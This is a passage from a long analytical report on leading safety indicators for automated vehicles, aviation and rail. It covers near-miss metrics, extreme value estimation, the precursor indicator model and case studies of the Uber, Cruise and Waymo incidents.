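- **Braking:** The car brakes at 6 m/s² for one second. It covers 9 metres and slows to 6 metres per second.
- **Post-encroachment time:** The remaining 15 metres take 2.5 seconds, so the car reaches the spot after 3.5 seconds. The pedestrian left it after 3, which gives a PET of 0.5 seconds.

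This is a close call by all three measures, but on a street with a 30 mph limit it would not count as a braking event under California's rules.

Time to collision (TTC) can also rank dangers in the wrong order. A car approaching another at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away has a TTC of 2 seconds, and the worst outcome is a scratch. At 20 metres per second from 60 metres away, the TTC is 3 seconds, but the collision could kill. Antonsson cites earlier research which found that severe conflicts have a low TTC, but not all conflicts with a low TTC are severe. He proposes a measure that combines distance and relative speed. As of 2024, he had not published evidence that it correlates with collisions.

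Hard braking can be recorded without information about other road users, so even a phone can do it. The lack of that information is also the measure's main weakness. A skilled driver who stops for a child produces the same reading as a careless one who looks up just in time, and a driver who never looks up may hit the child without braking at all.

### Do near misses predict crashes among human drivers?

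Researchers have tested this with naturalistic driving studies, which record everyday driving using cameras and sensors fitted to ordinary people's cars. The best known is the 100-Car Study, which Virginia Tech carried out for NHTSA. It defined a near-crash as an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, such as braking harder than about 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity). Analysts who watched the videos also used their own judgement.

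The study recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes in total, or about 11 near-crashes for each crash. Antonsson gives a ratio of about 30, perhaps because he uses the figures for certain types of event. A company that wants to convert near misses into expected crashes therefore has to match its definition of a near miss closely to the study's.

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies*, used the same data and found a strong relationship between the frequencies of crashes and near-crashes. They found no evidence that the two had different causes. Including near-crashes made their estimates of what increases risk more precise but also biased.

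*Internal Validation of Near-Crashes in Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Jonasson and Rootzén, 2014) is less reassuring. It covers only events in which the driver hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle in front. The near-crashes differed significantly from the crashes, so they were not simply milder versions of them. The two papers are compatible, because near-crashes can rise and fall with crashes overall and still be a poor guide to how a particular type of crash develops.

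*Hard-Braking Events as Indicators of Road Segment Crash Risk* (Google Research, 2026) is more recent and covers far more driving. It compares hard braking recorded through the Android Auto car system with crash records in California and Virginia. Road segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates, and 18 times as many segments had a hard-braking event as had a reported crash. A highway department can use braking data to find a dangerous slip road before many people are hurt there.

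All these findings come from comparing drivers or places, but a fleet operator needs to know whether an increase in hard braking this month means more crashes next month. A badly designed junction produces both hard braking and crashes year after year, so the two can be strongly related across a city even if changes in braking never precede changes in crashes.

### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

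Traffic researchers use extreme value theory to estimate the collision rate without waiting for collisions. They apply it to the shortest PETs or TTCs, much as hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a few decades of river levels.

They first choose a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep every encounter with a shorter PET. For each one, they calculate how far it fell below the threshold, y = u − PET. If the threshold is strict enough, the theory says that these values approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

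P(Y > y) = (1 + ξ · y / σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how quickly the most extreme values become rare. A collision corresponds to a PET of zero, so y equals u and the probability that a near miss becomes a collision is

p = (1 + ξ · u / σ)^(−1/ξ).

If ξ is zero, this becomes e^(−u/σ). If ξ is negative, y has a largest possible value, and the formula gives zero probability beyond it.

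The result is very sensitive to ξ. With u = 1.5 seconds and σ = 0.3 seconds, 1,000 near misses would lead to the following numbers of collisions:

| ξ | Expected collisions per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.05 | 3.2 |
| −0.10 | 1.0 |
| −0.15 | 0.1 |
| −0.20 | 0 |

A fit to 1,000 near misses typically leaves an uncertainty in ξ of about ±0.05. If the best estimate is −0.10 and σ stays the same, the expected number of collisions could range from 0.1 to 3.2. Reporting only the middle value therefore gives a false impression of accuracy.

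In *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) used PETs measured at intersections with traffic lights to estimate the number of right-angle collisions, and found a promising relationship between the estimates and crash records. Crash records can confirm an estimate only roughly, though. If an intersection had 8 collisions in four years, the 95% confidence interval for its expected number runs from about 3.5 to 16, so the records could not distinguish an accurate estimate from one that is wrong by a factor of almost two.

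The method is more useful for ranking intersections than for proving that a fleet is safe. It also doesn't account for collisions that develop differently from near misses. A driver who has fallen asleep, for example, may crash without a series of increasingly close calls beforehand.

### Do these relationships hold for automated vehicles?

Part of the evidence should carry over to robotaxis, because they share the road with human drivers, who still cut in, run red lights and follow too closely. If a planning program starts to leave less room at junctions, ordinary variation in the other drivers' behaviour should turn more encounters into near misses and a few more into collisions. A fleet operator can also record every encounter with the same sensors and compare rates from month to month without needing a ratio from human drivers.

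However, the same TTC can mean something different when a computer is driving. In the example with the pedestrian 24 metres away, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react has only 6 metres left and would have to brake at 12 m/s² to stop in time, which is more than ordinary tyres allow. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds has 20.4 metres left and needs only 3.5 m/s². A TTC of 2 seconds is therefore an emergency for the person but fairly routine for the computer. A threshold based on human driving would count too many close calls for the automated car and exaggerate its crash risk.

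Hard braking can be a cause of crashes as well as a warning sign. A study cited by the California State Assembly found that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA also investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over inappropriate hard braking. A person who brakes hard is usually reacting to a danger in front, but an automated car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Both cases raise the same indicator, but engineers would respond to the first by making the car brake earlier and to the second by making it brake less.

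Human drivers and automated detectors differ most in how their perception fails. A distracted driver usually looks up eventually, sometimes in time to avoid a crash, which produces many near misses for each crash. A detector that cannot recognise a person in a certain costume may miss that person in every frame until impact. Such failures could produce far fewer than 11 near misses per crash.

Near misses are therefore a reasonable indicator of how well a car plans and controls its movements, provided the company establishes the relationship between near misses and crashes for its own vehicles, but a weak indicator of what the car fails to detect. Perren and colleagues recommend collecting comparable data on human driving through a new naturalistic study or cameras in ordinary fleets. The data would give regulators a baseline for near misses, but would not show how many near misses by an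 automated car correspond to one crash.

### Crash records of driverless fleets

Most American data on automated-vehicle crashes come from NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which the automated system was active during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. In June 2025, NHTSA set a $1,000 property-damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, so the total number of reported crashes can fall after that date even if just as many occur. California has adopted the same format and will keep requiring these reports even if the federal government ends its order.

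Companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. This count is a poor measure of safety because NHTSA's reporting order does not collect mileage. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while the rate per million miles fell. California's new mileage reporting requirement will let researchers calculate crash rates for that state without relying on what the companies publish.

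*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles by researchers who work for or with Waymo. It used crashes from the federal reports and mileage from the company to calculate crash rates, and compared these with the rates for human drivers on the same types of road in the same cities. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

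Waymo's later figures cover 271.3 million miles. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, repeats the company's claimed reductions but gives no intervals. They can be estimated from the number of crashes:

| Crashes | Waymo's count | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With any injury | about 183 (0.67 per million miles) | about 1,020 (3.7 per million miles) | 82% | 79% to 85% |
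| With serious injury or death | about 3 (0.01 per million miles) | about 58 (0.21 per million miles) | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals don't include error in the human benchmark, which is harder to estimate because people don't report all their minor crashes. Even so, the benchmark would have to be too high by a factor of five to cancel an 82% reduction. There is strong evidence that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in comparable conditions, but it applies only to one company and to the roads and software versions included in the mileage.

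### How a good average can hide a deterioration

Kusano and colleagues' data end in January 2025. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public later that year, so their result cannot show how safe that service is. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, even though the overall crash rate was falling.

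The two facts are compatible. Suppose a fleet drives 0.1% of its miles past freeway construction, and the risk of an injury crash there rises to ten times the average. The fleet's overall injury crash rate would increase from 0.67 to about 0.676 per million miles. Over the 17 million miles that a fleet might drive with one software version, this would add about 0.1 expected injury crashes.

A change in where the fleet drives can even reverse the trend. In the following example, a new software version is worse on every kind of road, but the company has meanwhile expanded into the suburbs:

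| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million city miles | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Injury crashes per million suburban miles | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Share of miles in the city | 80% | 50% |
| Overall rate | 0.68 | 0.575 |

The published rate improves by 15%, although the risk has risen by an eighth in the city and by a quarter in the suburbs. A company can avoid mistaking this for an improvement in safety by comparing rates on the same type of road, but each comparison then contains fewer crashes. Even with all road types combined, a version expected to have 11 injury crashes would need to have about 18 before the excess could be clearly distinguished from chance.

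An average can also hide differences in risk between groups of road users. The Law Commissions whose advice Perren and colleagues follow wanted automated vehicles not to endanger one group more than another, even if they are safer overall. If collisions between cars fell by 1,000 a year and collisions with pedestrians rose by 100, the total would fall by 900, but a pedestrian detector could have become much worse.

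California's new reports would miss events like the construction-zone incidents, because a driverless car that enters a closed lane at a steady speed does not brake hard, become immobilised or crash, and has no test driver to take over. The state could learn of such an event from a police officer, who may now issue the company a notice of noncompliance, or from other drivers' videos. An indicator would have to count incursions into closed lanes directly, for example by comparing the fleet's routes with the road authority's closure records.

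### Has an indicator ever worsened first?

No published study appears to show an indicator getting worse in an automated fleet before its crash rate rose. The disengagement studies use annual totals with changing definitions. The naturalistic driving studies concern human drivers. The crash comparisons do not include earlier readings of near misses, braking or perception errors.

The freeway incursions come closest to a leading indicator that someone acted on. Similar incidents had occurred in May 2026, and the DMV imposed its restriction after they recurred in November, although there had been no injury or collision in the construction zones. The decision was sensible because workers on foot have little protection from a car that enters a closed lane. However, the case cannot confirm that incursions predict crashes, because the restriction stopped the driving in which those crashes would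 have happened.

A proper test would need monthly figures for the indicator, mileage and crashes, separated by software version and road type. Researchers would fix the threshold and expected delay in advance, then check how often a rise in the indicator was followed by a rise in crashes.

California's new data will supply only part of what this test needs. The state receives reports of braking events from test vehicles, which drive about 9 million miles a year. At Waymo's rate, they would have about six injury crashes over that distance, too few to show a trend. The commercial fleets have many more crashes, but they don't have to report braking events. Waymo and its competitors could run the test now with their own records, but the result would be convincing only if they also published the cases where the indicator failed.

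## Incident precursors in aviation and rail operations

Airlines and railways have collected data on accident precursors for far longer than robotaxi companies have. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, defines precursors as incidents that are part of an accident's causal chain but may do no harm themselves. Nearly all the airline and railway data concern systems without learned components.

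### From flight data to unstable approaches

An airliner's flight data recorder logs airspeed, pitch, roll, control movements, thrust and many other parameters. In flight data monitoring, analysts set upper and lower limits for these parameters, and software finds every time a value goes beyond its limit, called an exceedance. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) gives the example of unstable approaches, in which an aircraft about to land flies at the wrong speed or strays from the radio beams that mark the correct path. If an airline allows up to 10 knots above the target speed, an approach at 14 knots above the target counts as unstable even if the aircraft lands normally.

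The airline then uses these counts in its safety management system. Analysts check whether exceedances are becoming more common at a particular airport or with one type of aircraft, and US rules require the airline to correct the deficiencies it finds. The committee behind the report knew of exceedances that analysts had traced to specific flight instructors. Its members had also seen organisations collect and analyse all the required data without visibly changing anything as a result.

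Unstable approaches are strongly related to accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation found that they were a causal factor in 66% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997, and has estimated that about 4% of all approaches are unstable. These figures suggest that an unstable approach is more than 40 times as likely to end in an accident as a stable one. The comparison is rough because investigators judged each accident individually, while software applies fixed limits to routine flights. Nearly all unstable approaches still end safely. If one approach in a million led to an accident, about one unstable approach in 60,000 would.

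These figures do not show whether an airline's accident risk rises after its unstable approaches become more frequent. Outside researchers can rarely test this because airlines keep their data confidential. In *WP2 Final Report*, Aghdassi, Roelen and colleagues (2014) propose linking each indicator to precursors and to a causal model of air accidents. Those links would give an airline a reason to expect the relationship, but the airline would still need accident data to confirm it.

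### Shortening the delay

Airlines usually analyse recordings after a flight, so the results can only help later flights. NASA's work on in-time safety management aims to give warnings early enough to help the flight in progress. Brat, Ellis and Brandt, in *AI/ML Assurance*, describe services that monitor weather, GPS quality, other traffic and the aircraft's condition. A drone whose GPS signal degrades, for example, could change its route or make an emergency landing.

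NASA has also been adding machine-learning tools to ASIAS, a programme in which US airlines and the FAA pool their safety data. In early results, the tools found 11 safety events and raised 35 false alarms, a precision of 24%. In one case, they detected signs of an unstable approach 14 seconds before an exceedance. In another, they detected possible mode confusion, in which pilots misunderstand what the autopilot is doing, 25 to 35 seconds before the aircraft exceeded a speed limit.

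That precision is workable for analysts but probably not for pilots. Brat and colleagues do not report how many flights were searched or how many events were missed, so the tools' sensitivity is unknown. The lead times are also measured only up to the exceedance, and most exceedances do not end in an accident.

An earlier NASA program, sequenceMiner, searched for unusual behaviour without preset limits. It learned the normal order of pilots' button presses from thousands of flights. It then flagged a flight on which a pilot had pressed the autopilot switch repeatedly 16 minutes, 4 minutes and 1 minute before landing. An expert confirmed that the pilot had been confused about the mode. Engineers could search a learned component's outputs for unusual sequences in the same way, but an expert would still have to judge each one.

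### Signals passed at danger

A signal passed at danger (SPAD) occurs when a train passes a stop signal without permission. On 19 June 2026, a train passed a red signal south of Bedford and ran into a stationary train at almost 50 mph, killing a driver and injuring more than 160 passengers, according to Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026).

Most SPADs are far less serious. *Signals passed at danger*, a guide from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, explains that in most cases the train stops within the overlap, a clear stretch of track usually extending 183 metres beyond the signal. Since 2001, the industry has ranked each SPAD from 0 to 28 by its actual and possible consequences. SPADs ranked up to 15 carry little or no risk, and those ranked above 20 have the highest potential for serious harm.

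The ranking lets the industry track the risk separately from the number of events. Between March 2001 and September 2006, SPAD risk fell by around 80% as railways made improvements, including installing a system that automatically brakes a train after it passes a red signal. By March 2013, the risk had fallen to about 60% of the 2006 level, or 12% of the 2001 level. The braking system limits the consequences of a SPAD but does not prevent it, so a simple count would have missed much of the improvement.

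More recently, the number of SPADs has risen, while the estimated risk has risen and then fallen. In 2023/24, the risk rose significantly because a fairly small number of trains reached the conflict point, where they could have hit another train, according to RSSB's *Train operations*. The following year, the number of SPADs rose by 6% to 306, according to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*, but ORR's *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025* reports that the risk declined.

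Precursor rates also depend on how exposure is measured. Empty trains make up about 4% of British trains but account for 18% of SPADs, which is about five times as many per train as the others. RSSB points out that empty trains probably meet more red signals. If they meet five times as many, their drivers are no more likely than others to pass any one of them. The number of SPADs per red signal approached would show whether their drivers are more careless. The failover barrier in Denney and Pai's taxiing example similarly requires a count of demands.

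### The Precursor Indicator Model

Fatal train accidents are too rare to show how risk changes from year to year. Britain had none for 13 years, between the derailments at Grayrigg in 2007 and Carmont in 2020. By the zero-failure bound, the underlying rate could still have been as high as about one every four years. Fatal collisions followed at Talerddig in 2024 and near Bedford in 2026, making three fatal accidents in under six years.

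RSSB therefore developed the Precursor Indicator Model (PIM). RSSB's *Network Rail and risk groups use PIM to track train accident risk* reports that the model tracks 60 precursors, 44 of which RSSB updates from a shared industry database. The precursors include SPADs, objects on the line and problems with structures. Collier's *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model* explains that the model adjusts for growth in rail traffic and weights outcomes by severity, counting one death as 10 major injuries.

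A simplified version of such an index is

R = Σ nᵢ · pᵢ · cᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of precursor events of type i, pᵢ is the chance that one of them leads to an accident, and cᵢ is the average harm in such an accident, measured in deaths and their equivalent in injuries. A collision with three deaths and ten major injuries has a harm of 4.

The figures in the following example are invented, except for one weight. RSSB's *Signals passed at danger* estimates that a train has a 1 in 80 chance of a collision if it passes the point where an accident could occur.

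| Precursor | Events, year 1 | Events, year 2 | Chance of an accident | Average harm | Risk, year 1 | Risk, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAD, train stops before the conflict point | 250 | 290 | about 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| SPAD, train passes the conflict point | 8 | 4 | 1 in 80 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Broken rail | 100 | 100 | 1 in 500 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Object on the line | 50 | 60 | 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
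| Total | 408 | 454 | | | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The number of events rises by 11%, but the risk falls by 16%. If traffic has grown by 5%, the risk per train-mile is down by 20%. But the fall depends entirely on four fewer trains passing the conflict point. If the expected number were still 8 a year, there would be a 10% chance of seeing 4 or fewer. Weighting makes the index more relevant to safety, but the index fluctuates more because it depends on fewer events.

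RSSB's *An Overview of The Precursor Indicator Model* states that RSSB checks the weights by tracking how often each precursor leads to an accident and by calibrating the PIM against the Safety Risk Model, its long-term estimate of risk across the network. Accident records are a weak check on the rarest outcomes. With eight trains a year passing the conflict point, a weight of 1 in 80 implies an average of one collision in ten years, and a weight of 1 in 40 implies two. Even if the lower weight is correct, there is a 26% chance of two or more collisions in a decade, so ten years of records would hardly help distinguish the two weights. Agreement with the Safety Risk Model doesn't show which weight is correct either, because calibration makes the two models agree.

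A separate version, the Hybrid PIM, uses data from a longer period to smooth out the effect of extreme weather, according to RSSB's *Hybrid Precursor Indicator Model Dashboard* (2024). It is steadier but slower to show a real deterioration.

A falling index can also give false reassurance about a particular train or place. According to ORR's report for 2024–25, the risk from both SPADs and poor adhesion (slippery rails) had declined, but the Talerddig collision, in which a train could not stop because of low adhesion, happened that year. One collision is consistent with a lower risk, but a national average could not have shown the railway the conditions on that stretch of track.

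### Do minor events predict severe ones?

The case for tracking minor events goes back to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If such a ratio is stable, a company can estimate its risk of severe accidents from the number of minor events, and reduce that risk by preventing minor events. Kyriakidis, Hirsch and Majumdar (2012) apply the same idea to metros, suggesting that fewer precursors may mean a lower probability of serious accidents.

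Some evidence links precursors to accidents. Unstable approaches are much more common before landing accidents than in ordinary flights, and the 100-Car Study found that drivers' crashes and near-crashes were strongly related. On railways, the link is partly logical, because a train must pass a red signal before it can hit a train beyond that signal.

Critics answer that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that the company had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

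Kyriakidis and colleagues found a similar divide in metros. Those that scored higher on a measure of safety maturity recorded fewer injuries, but the score did not correlate with precursors or deaths. This fits the critics' argument, but the sample may have been too small to show a correlation. CoMET, the benchmarking group described in *Improving railway safety* (Kyriakidis, Hirsch and Majumdar, 2017), had 12 members. With one data point per member, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

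The disagreement largely disappears once the type of minor event is specified. A SPAD can lead to a collision, but a passenger slipping on wet stairs does not, so a company should expect SPADs to predict collisions much better than its overall injury rate does.

Even for signals passed at danger (SPADs), the ratio of incidents to collisions is not constant. SPAD risk fell by 80% between 2001 and 2006, so if the number of SPADs had stayed the same, there would have been five times as many for each expected collision in 2006 as in 2001. Changing the fallback system behind a pedestrian detector could alter the ratio of missed pedestrians to collisions just as much.

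### What carries over to learned components

**Common event definitions** would help in measuring the safety of any technology. Roelen, Verstraeten and colleagues (2014), in *Framework Safety Performance Indicators*, found that airlines sometimes measured safety in fundamentally different ways. They recommend tying each indicator unambiguously to events in Europe's shared classification of aviation occurrences, with a suitable measure of exposure. Developers of obstacle detectors could likewise agree on what counts as a late detection and report the number per thousand objects passed.

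Sharing data takes time and discipline. ASIAS took more than 15 years to develop, partly because airlines and unions wanted to know who would see the data and for what purpose. British operators completed cause forms for only 404 of 918 SPADs between April 2021 and December 2024. After RSSB gave operators data-quality scorecards, training and individual reviews, the share of SPADs since April 2021 with completed forms reached 95%, according to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* (2026). A shared database of detector errors would need similar attention.

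Other strengths of the aviation and rail systems depend on conditions that learned components do not meet. Railways can use the same precursor weights for years because signals and brakes change slowly, but the precursor weights for a detector may become obsolete each time it is retrained.

Both industries also rely heavily on people who notice problems. NASA's voluntary reporting system received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. In Britain, rail staff used a confidential service to report faulty track magnets that set off cab warnings when there was no danger ahead. They worried that drivers were getting used to ignoring the warnings. The railway had classified these faults as safe failures, so a count of dangerous failures would have left them out. A driverless train has nobody in the cab to make such a report, and the National Academies warn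 that automation may leave pilots less able to notice safety problems.

The causal chains are also less well understood. Investigators know how a SPAD leads to a collision, but nobody has a figure comparable to 1 in 80 for a low-confidence detection or an out-of-distribution input. The National Academies point out that current flight data do not readily reveal when software works as programmed but has a faulty specification or is outside its intended context. They suggest that flight-critical software could record each time it reaches a design limit or assumption. Manufacturers would have to plan for this early, because changing certified software to record its internal data is expensive.

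No airline, railway or manufacturer appears to have published monitoring results for a learned component, either from regular service or from a trial long enough to show a trend. NASA's tools for ASIAS use machine learning to monitor flights, not learned components on board. EASA's guidance and the safe.trAIn project describe how to monitor such components but give no operating results.

Railways could start collecting these results before they remove drivers from trains. An obstacle detector in shadow mode could log every object it detects, and drivers could report the obstacles they see. Comparing the two records would reveal some of the detector's misses.

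## Incident investigations: what could be seen beforehand

After a crash, investigators can search a company's records for warnings that it overlooked. If they find none, the company needs a new monitor. If the logs contain a warning that nobody counted, it needs to analyze its existing logs better. If a count rose while the company went on operating as before, it needs a rule that requires someone to act on the count.

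### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at just over 40 mph.

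The car's software labelled the pedestrian alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software assumed that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" was moving along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car, and that an "unknown" object was standing still. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

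The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then waited another second before reacting, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, and the operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone.

Uber could have measured the unstable labels long before the crash. Like the flicker rate, the number of times a tracked object changes its label can be measured without ground truth, and ordinary test drives would have supplied plenty of data. A more basic flaw was that Uber's engineers had not designed the system to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They might have found this gap by checking which objects changed labels most often.

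The record of earlier crashes was much less informative. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the preceding 18 months. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, so the total mainly reflected other people's driving. In one of the other four, the test car struck a bent post beside a bicycle lane.

Uber also recorded its operators with cameras inside the cars but rarely reviewed the recordings. It could have used them to measure how much of the time operators watched the road. The safety case for a test car depends on that figure because the operator is the last safeguard. According to CollisionWeek, the NTSB found that an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division contributed to the crash.

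### Cruise's car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres, but she survived.

The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong (Carrier Management, 2024). The software labelled the crash as a side collision (Fortune, 2024). Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side collision, and was dangerous here only because the label was wrong.

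Cruise could hardly have learnt of this from earlier cases of the same failure. It later estimated that, with the old software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver by the time of the crash, so the expected number of such crashes was between 0.05 and 0.5.

The individual errors may have been more common than the accident itself. After every minor collision, Cruise could have compared the car's label for the impact with the video and counted the mistakes. A side-collision label for a bump at the front would have been a warning even if nobody was hurt. Cruise could have measured this error rate without anyone being trapped under a car, though it would have needed dozens of minor collisions to get a usable figure.

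The public evidence on who knew what is less complete. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, had both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as clients. The firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but not those of General Motors. According to Fortune, the investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening.

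California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the department, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. A regulator that relies on a company for its indicators also risks not being told about events less visible than a crash.

### Waymo's cars and closed gates

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 robotaxis because the cars could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. Its robotaxis had been in 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone, and Waymo had updated the cars before it announced the recall.

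These collisions were lagging indicators for the driving software but leading indicators for injuries. They were specific enough to act on because all sixteen involved the same type of object, which pointed to a weakness in how the software handled it. Sixteen crashes of all kinds would have been unremarkable for a fleet of that size. NHTSA had learned of about half of the collisions when it opened its investigation in May 2024, so the pattern was visible from outside Waymo before the company's final fix.

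### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. Starting in September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause and most of the early dates.

| Date | Event |
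|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs a new software release across much of its fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and drives on; Waymo's field monitoring picks up the event |
| October | Engineers analyse a rising rate of such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent software fix |
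| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district cites 19 violations and demands a pause during bus hours |
| 1 December | The district records another violation |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall that covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker answers its question wrongly |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix was adequate |

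The cause was a change in how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's software has a rule to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The rule was older than the update and had not caused this problem before.

Measuring recall on images of school buses would probably not have revealed this error, because the cars were already stopping or had stopped when it occurred. Waymo found it by counting passing events. The count worked as a leading indicator because the rate rose and engineers traced the rise to a particular behaviour before any collision.

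The response was slower than the detection. Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on the fix and another 18 to install it everywhere. All 12 police citations that Waymo linked to the behaviour date from this period. The recall report mentions the rising rate but no threshold at which Waymo would have had to restrict its cars.

The school district had its own evidence from bus cameras that film vehicles passing illegally. The Independent reports that children were visible in seven of the videos. A letter quoted by Government Technology describes a car passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

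The district asked Waymo to stop driving during morning pick-up and afternoon drop-off. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined the district's request. The company considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo had some grounds for this. There had been no collisions, and its Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Human drivers do so often, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the incident of 12 January. But a fair comparison needs the violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both robotaxis and human drivers. The district had a count of violations, but only Waymo could have supplied the number of encounters for its cars.

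A temporary restriction would also have been less disruptive than closing the service, since it would have applied for only a few hours on school days. Waymo was more cautious after its cars had trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026).

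Pickford, an official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026), said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while Waymo paid its tickets on time and its cars kept passing buses. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can repeat a mistake until engineers fix the software. A second violation by a different car is therefore stronger evidence of a common fault than one by a different person would be.

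### Whether the school-bus fix worked

In a letter of 5 November, Waymo said that updates were in place. Five violations followed, and the district first concluded from them that the fix had failed. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint. But Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, three days before the district wrote, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Checking this would mean matching each violation to the software version in the car, as UL 4600 requires for SPI data.

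Later violations are better evidence. The 1 December violation came two weeks after the installation was complete. By mid-January, the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The incident of 12 January unfolded differently from the one described in the recall. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan on whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

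Repairing the priority-vehicle rule could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person, so the number of violations combined at least two kinds of failure. An indicator based on requests for remote assistance would have recorded this request as normal operation. Waymo could instead have checked a sample of the answers against the video and tracked the share that were wrong.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after Waymo completed its fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not found that the fix failed.

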